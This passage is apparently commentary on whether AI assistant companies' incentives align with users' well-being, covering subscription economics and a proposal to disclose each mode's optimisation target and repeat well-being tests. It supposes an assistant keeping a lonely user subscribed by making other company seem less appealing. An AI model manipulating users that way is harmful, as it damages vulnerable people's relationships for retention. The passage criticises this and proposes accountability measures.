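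OpenAI argues that its goals align with its users' because people pay for help that works. This argument is convincing when customers can tell whether the help worked. A software company that pays for Cursor will eventually find out if the code keeps breaking. The argument is less convincing for a lonely person who talks to an assistant every night and may stay subscribed because the assistant has made other company seem less appealing.

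The incentives don't all favour more use. Under a flat monthly subscription, each extra conversation uses computing power that the company pays for, so it makes the most profit from someone who keeps paying and seldom uses the assistant. An employer or a health service that pays for the assistant may care more about results than about how much people enjoy using it, and could require follow-up data in the contract.

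Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode of an assistant is optimised for, and to repeat the same well-being tests after every major update. The disclosure would have to name the specific outcome, because subscriber retention after 90 days is also a delayed outcome, and a company that trained its assistant to increase it could truthfully say that it was optimising for the long term.
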